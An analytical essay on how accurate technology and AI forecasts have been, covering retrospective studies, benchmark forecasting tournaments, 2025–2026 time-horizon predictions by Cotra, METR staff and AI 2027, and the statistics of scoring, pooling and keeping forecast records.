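*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) found that quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones. Experts were better at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods gave better estimates of when.

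Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, tested forecasts made at least ten years ahead, taken from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. The researchers found 761 forecasts precise enough to assess, checked 435 and used 423 in their tests. A forecast counted as a success if its predicted date was off by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and that date, so a 1990 forecast for 2000 had to come true between 1997 and 2003.

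| Method | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 38 of 78 | 49% |
| Qualitative trends | 15 of 36 | 42% |
| Models | 41 of 107 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 40 of 128 | 31% |
| Random guess (calculated) | | 21% |
| Expert opinion | 10 of 58 | 17% |

Trend methods clearly did better than experts in this sample, but all but one of the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND Corporation report. Some of its predictions were so vague that the technology they described seemed to exist already. The quantitative forecasts came from only three documents, whose success rates were 20%, 43% and 68%, so the choice of document mattered more than the choice of method.

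Mullins also concludes that every method beats guessing, but the test does not show this. It only failed to prove that the experts' 17% was worse than 21%. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* finds the random-guess baseline unconvincing, although Open Philanthropy commissioned Mullins's study. It adds that long-range forecasts rarely come with probabilities and are often too vague to judge. For example, a 1964 forecast predicted a central data store with "wide access", which came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands of people or billions.

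The 30% rule would be very generous for AI. On a two-year forecast it allows an error of 7.2 months, which is two doublings at the recent pace of one every 3.6 months, so a predicted time horizon could be four times too long and still count as a success.

### The 2021 forecasts for MATH

Tournaments avoid many of these problems by setting exact questions, asking for probabilities and fixing a date for scoring. In August 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for four AI benchmarks from Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. The forecasters predicted the best score on each benchmark as of 30 June in each year from 2022 to 2025. Steinhardt (2022) reported the first results in *AI forecasting one year in*.

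MATH, a set of competition problems, produced the biggest surprise. The best model scored 6.9% when the contest began. Forecasters expected the top score to reach 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%, a level they had not expected until about 2025. On the logit scale, they predicted a gain of 0.7 and the actual gain was 2.6. They also expected 57% on MMLU, the 57-subject exam, and the result was about 68%. Both results were in the far tails of the forecast distributions. Video recognition improved somewhat faster than predicted, while recognition of deliberately distorted images improved somewhat more slowly.

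Forecasters had almost no trend to extend, because MATH was new and researchers had tested few models on it. Progress on other benchmarks soon after their release would have been a better baseline. A reader of Steinhardt's post gave the example of LAMBADA, a language test on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

Hypermind's website limited how wide a range forecasters could enter, which explains some of their overconfidence. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record whose software had no such limit. Even so, the 50.3% reached in 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026. The timing made the contest forecasts look worse, because the record result came out on the day of the deadline. A day later, it would have counted only towards the 2023 question.

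The next year went better for forecasters who gave detailed reasons. Steinhardt registered his own forecasts in July 2022, listing the improvements he expected and how many points each might add. According to *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), the best MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. Because he had published his reasons, he could check them too. He had named most of the sources of progress but had forgotten that developers usually train larger models on more data.

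Hypermind's forecasters missed again on MMLU. Their median for 2023 was only 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated that combining two published methods would give 74.2%. Across both benchmarks, he ranked the forecasting site Metaculus about level with himself, followed by the experts and then the superforecasters from a separate tournament, with Hypermind last. Two questions are very few for a ranking, and Steinhardt was judging his own forecasts along with the others.

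### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The 2022 tournament brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, generalists with outstanding records in earlier contests. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, pandemics and nuclear war. By 2025 the organisers knew the answers to 38 of them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to what happened in AI.

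| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts' median date for the Olympiad gold was 2030, about eight years after the forecasting tournament, and the superforecasters' was 2035, about 13 years after it. The gold came less than three years after the tournament.

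The same forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $3.50 from experts and $4.50 from superforecasters. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.60 million from experts and 0.32 million from superforecasters. Adjusting all technology forecasts towards faster progress would have improved the AI forecasts but made the climate forecasts worse.

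Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Individually, they failed to beat either of two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that continued the trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was probably enough to beat the no-change algorithm but not the trend algorithm.

This is good evidence for pooling forecasts but weaker evidence for extrapolating AI trends. The Institute explains that the algorithms did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Assuming no change would have produced very poor forecasts of the AI benchmarks.

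In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a panel of 339 experts who answer questions about AI roughly every month. Unlike a single tournament, regular surveys can show how experts change their forecasts after a surprise and whether the changes make the forecasts more accurate.

### What forecasters expected of 2025

A survey by the website AI Digest drew 421 forecasters, most of them early in their careers and expecting rapid progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The last column below shows the actual gain divided by the predicted gain, with gains measured in logits for percentages and in raw scores for RE-Bench. A value of 1 means the median forecast was exactly right.

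| Benchmark | Start | Forecast | Result | Actual gain ÷ predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.5 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.9 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |

Forecasters were accurate on average but not on every test. Coding scores rose half as much as they expected, while scores on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, rose almost twice as much. Judging by the reasons they gave for their Cybench forecasts, some had not extended the existing trend, and many thought developers would avoid reporting high scores that might attract scrutiny.

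The forecasters' 80% intervals were about the right width for benchmarks. On average, 81% of the intervals for the five benchmarks contained the result. Only 58% contained the result for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median revenue forecast was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion.

An outdated starting figure accounts for about half of that miss. The survey listed revenue at the end of 2024 as $4.7 billion, using a number for OpenAI from August. The true year-end total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have raised revenue from $6.4 billion to $22 billion. That is still 28% too low, because revenue grew 4.8-fold.

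Forecasters also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its own models. They gave a 60% chance of an increase for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and all three ratings rose. Such forecasts are commonly graded with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better. These three forecasts average 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%.

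The survey also found that reacting to a surprising result made forecasters more accurate, even though they overreacted slightly. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 25%. Before the announcement, the median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result. Forecasts made afterwards were about 10% too high.

### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

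Ajeya Cotra, who came third in that survey, predicted on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would be 169 at the end of 2026. She simply extrapolated from the record of 154, which had been rising by 15.5 points a year. Epoch AI's November newsletter put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, so the trend line was about four months behind.

Cotra had no trend to extend for some of her other predictions. She was fairly sure that AI would still be unable to write, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal, and she expected about four in five predictions she was this sure of to be right. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours.

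Her original median forecast for the longest time horizon was 24 hours. After METR's result for Claude Opus 4.6, Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* raised her guess to over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported 27 hours, which was much closer to her original median.

The new guess is close to what someone would get by taking METR's estimate of 12 hours in February at face value and assuming very fast growth, since doubling every 3.6 months gives 95 hours by 31 December. But METR's estimate was very uncertain, so it should have counted for less.

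A forecaster can decide how far to revise a forecast after a new measurement by weighting the two by their precision. Cotra's January forecast implied a horizon of about 6.5 hours in early February. Her 20th and 80th percentiles for the end of the year, 15 and 40 hours, correspond to a standard deviation of 0.84 doublings. METR's 95% interval for its measurement, 5.3 to 66 hours, corresponds to 0.93 doublings. If her estimate for February was as uncertain as the one for December, the weighted average is 8.5 hours, which is 32% above her original forecast for February. Raising her year-end median by the same percentage gives 32 hours.

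This calculation leaves out some of Cotra's reasons to forecast more than 32 hours. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take people weeks or months. Cotra also suspected that horizons would soon rise faster, because people can split most very long projects into shorter tasks. METR has since changed its tasks. Even if the new ones make horizons look 2.3 times too short, the size of systematic error that ErnestScribbler considered, correcting for that would raise 27 hours to only 62.

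### METR's staff, Greenblatt and AI 2027

In late 2025, when the record time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, a small group of METR staff answered an informal poll about what the record would be at the end of 2026. Twelve people gave an average probability of 68% that it would pass 16 hours, and ten gave an average of 29% that it would pass 32 hours. A bell curve on the log scale that matches both averages has a median of about 22 hours. The forecasts applied only if METR was still reporting a comparable measure, which staff considered about 60% likely.

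At a horizon of 27 hours, the average Brier score for the two questions is 0.09, which is very good. But if the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach 35 hours by 31 December, and the score will be 0.30. That is worse than answering 50% to both questions, even though a median forecast of 22 hours would be too low by only two-thirds of a doubling. A single threshold can make a good forecast look bad, so it helps to ask about several thresholds or to score the whole range.

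Other trend-followers expected too much. Earlier in 2025, Ryan Greenblatt saw a reasonable case for very fast progress that year because developers were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. He later wrote that this might have meant eight-hour horizons by August. Reaching eight hours from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes in February would have required a doubling every 53 days. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes. Reinforcement learning did drive progress, but more slowly than the argument suggested. Eight hours was a possibility rather than Greenblatt's median, so scoring it properly requires knowing the probability he gave it.

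The AI 2027 scenario also started out too fast. It predicted that coding agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but no model had reached that level by December. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress in 2025 was 65% to 75% of the predicted pace. If that pace continued, a superhuman coder would arrive 31 to 35 months after the scenario's publication in April 2025 instead of 23, which moves the date from March 2027 to between November 2027 and March 2028.

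The scenario's grade depends heavily on what the grader measures, because a scenario with dozens of predictions can easily be too slow on one measure and too fast on another. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues judged that research was speeding up ahead of the scenario's schedule, while Naam found the scenario's time horizons far too long.

### Would plain extrapolation have done better?

Forecasters could have extrapolated the time horizon using either of two published growth rates, a doubling every seven months or every four. The table applies both rates to the best result known at the time.

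| Forecast | Forecaster's figure | Seven-month doubling | Four-month doubling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's fast case, August 2025 | 8 hours | 1.6 hours | 2.4 hours | 2.3 hours |
| METR staff, end of 2026 | 22 hours | 11 hours | 28 hours | 27 hours by November |
| Cotra in January, end of 2026 | 24 hours | 19 hours | 49 hours | 27 hours by November |

The four-month rate would have been much more accurate than Greenblatt's fast case and slightly more accurate than METR's staff, but not clearly more accurate than Cotra. If the record reaches 35 hours by the end of the year, her forecast and the four-month line will both be off by about half a doubling, in opposite directions. The seven-month rate was too slow each time.

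The baselines in the last two rows differ only because Cotra's row starts from Claude Opus 4.5, a slightly newer model than the one METR's staff started from. Starting from Opus 4.5 raises both extrapolations by about 75%.

Extrapolating a fast recent trend can also produce large errors. In July 2022, a forecaster could have drawn a line through the logits of the two MATH scores, 6.9% in August 2021 and 50.3% in June 2022, and extended it to June 2023. The forecast would have been about 95%, but the actual score was 69.6%. Steinhardt came much closer by estimating how much each likely improvement would add.

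Extrapolation would have beaten forecasters who ignored the trend or expected a sudden leap, but it had no consistent advantage over those who started from the trend and adjusted it moderately. For the Olympiad gold, there was no series of AI scores to extrapolate.

### Few questions, and not independent

All these results come from a small number of questions, and the same advances in language models affected most of them. If n questions have an average correlation of ρ, they contain about as much information as

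n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.7, the four AI questions in the persuasion tournament are worth 1.3 questions. Multiplying the superforecasters' four probabilities makes their bad luck look like a three-in-100,000 event. But if the outcomes always occurred together, it could have been as likely as 2.3%, the smallest of the four. Having hundreds of participants doesn't help, because they all answered about the same outcomes.

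The choice of questions also affects how much forecasters appear to underestimate change. Organisers tend to pick tests on which AI has room to improve and people expect it to. About half of the 2025 survey covered benchmarks related to AI research, because the survey was meant to track the view of the future behind AI 2027. Progress was slower than forecast on Steinhardt's distorted images, and Americans' concern about technology rose much less than the 2025 survey predicted. A record with more questions like these two would probably show less underestimation.

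MATH is a partial exception. At least one person told Steinhardt's group that the benchmark was pointless because models were so far from solving it, but its scores then rose faster than those of any other benchmark in the contest. The sample should therefore also include tests that look hopeless.

### Keeping a useful record

The forecaster first writes down a baseline and its date. A baseline for the time horizon specifies one growth rate, one starting model and one set of tasks. If there is no data series to extrapolate, the baseline can be how quickly AI reached similar milestones or improved on similar new tests.

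The forecaster then records the reason for each departure from the baseline and its size. A reason such as "Reinforcement learning is expanding, so add half a doubling" can then be checked separately from the final number. On the November figures, Cotra's first adjustment, from 19 hours to 24, cut the error from 0.5 doublings to 0.2. Her second, to over 100 hours, raised it to at least 1.9 doublings.

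Pooling several people's forecasts removes only the errors they do not share. If s is the standard deviation of the error they have in common and e that of each person's own error, the average of n forecasts has a variance of

s² + e²/n

If forecasters share an error of 0.5 doublings and each has an independent error of 1 doubling, a single forecaster's typical error is 1.1 doublings. Averaging ten forecasts cuts it to 0.6, and averaging 100 only to 0.5, because the shared error remains. Adding a few people who use different methods is therefore better than adding many who read the same charts. Forecasters should write down their own numbers before seeing anyone else's.

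When new evidence arrives, the forecaster adds a dated update and keeps the old forecast. Weighting the new result by its precision guards against overreacting to one model. With the old forecast on record, the forecaster can check later whether the updates helped. The updates to Cotra's time horizon forecast did not help.

Finally, the forecaster scores the baseline, the first forecast and every update in the same way, for example by the error in doublings and by whether the range contained the result. Judging whether the ranges are reliable takes many questions. If a forecaster's 80% ranges contain only 60% of outcomes in the long run, there is still a 34% chance that they will contain at least four out of five. With 30 independent questions, the chance that they will contain at least 24 falls to about 2%. AI benchmarks alone will rarely supply that many independent questions, so forecasters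 who want to know how good they are should also predict revenue, prices, elections and other outcomes that will be known soon.
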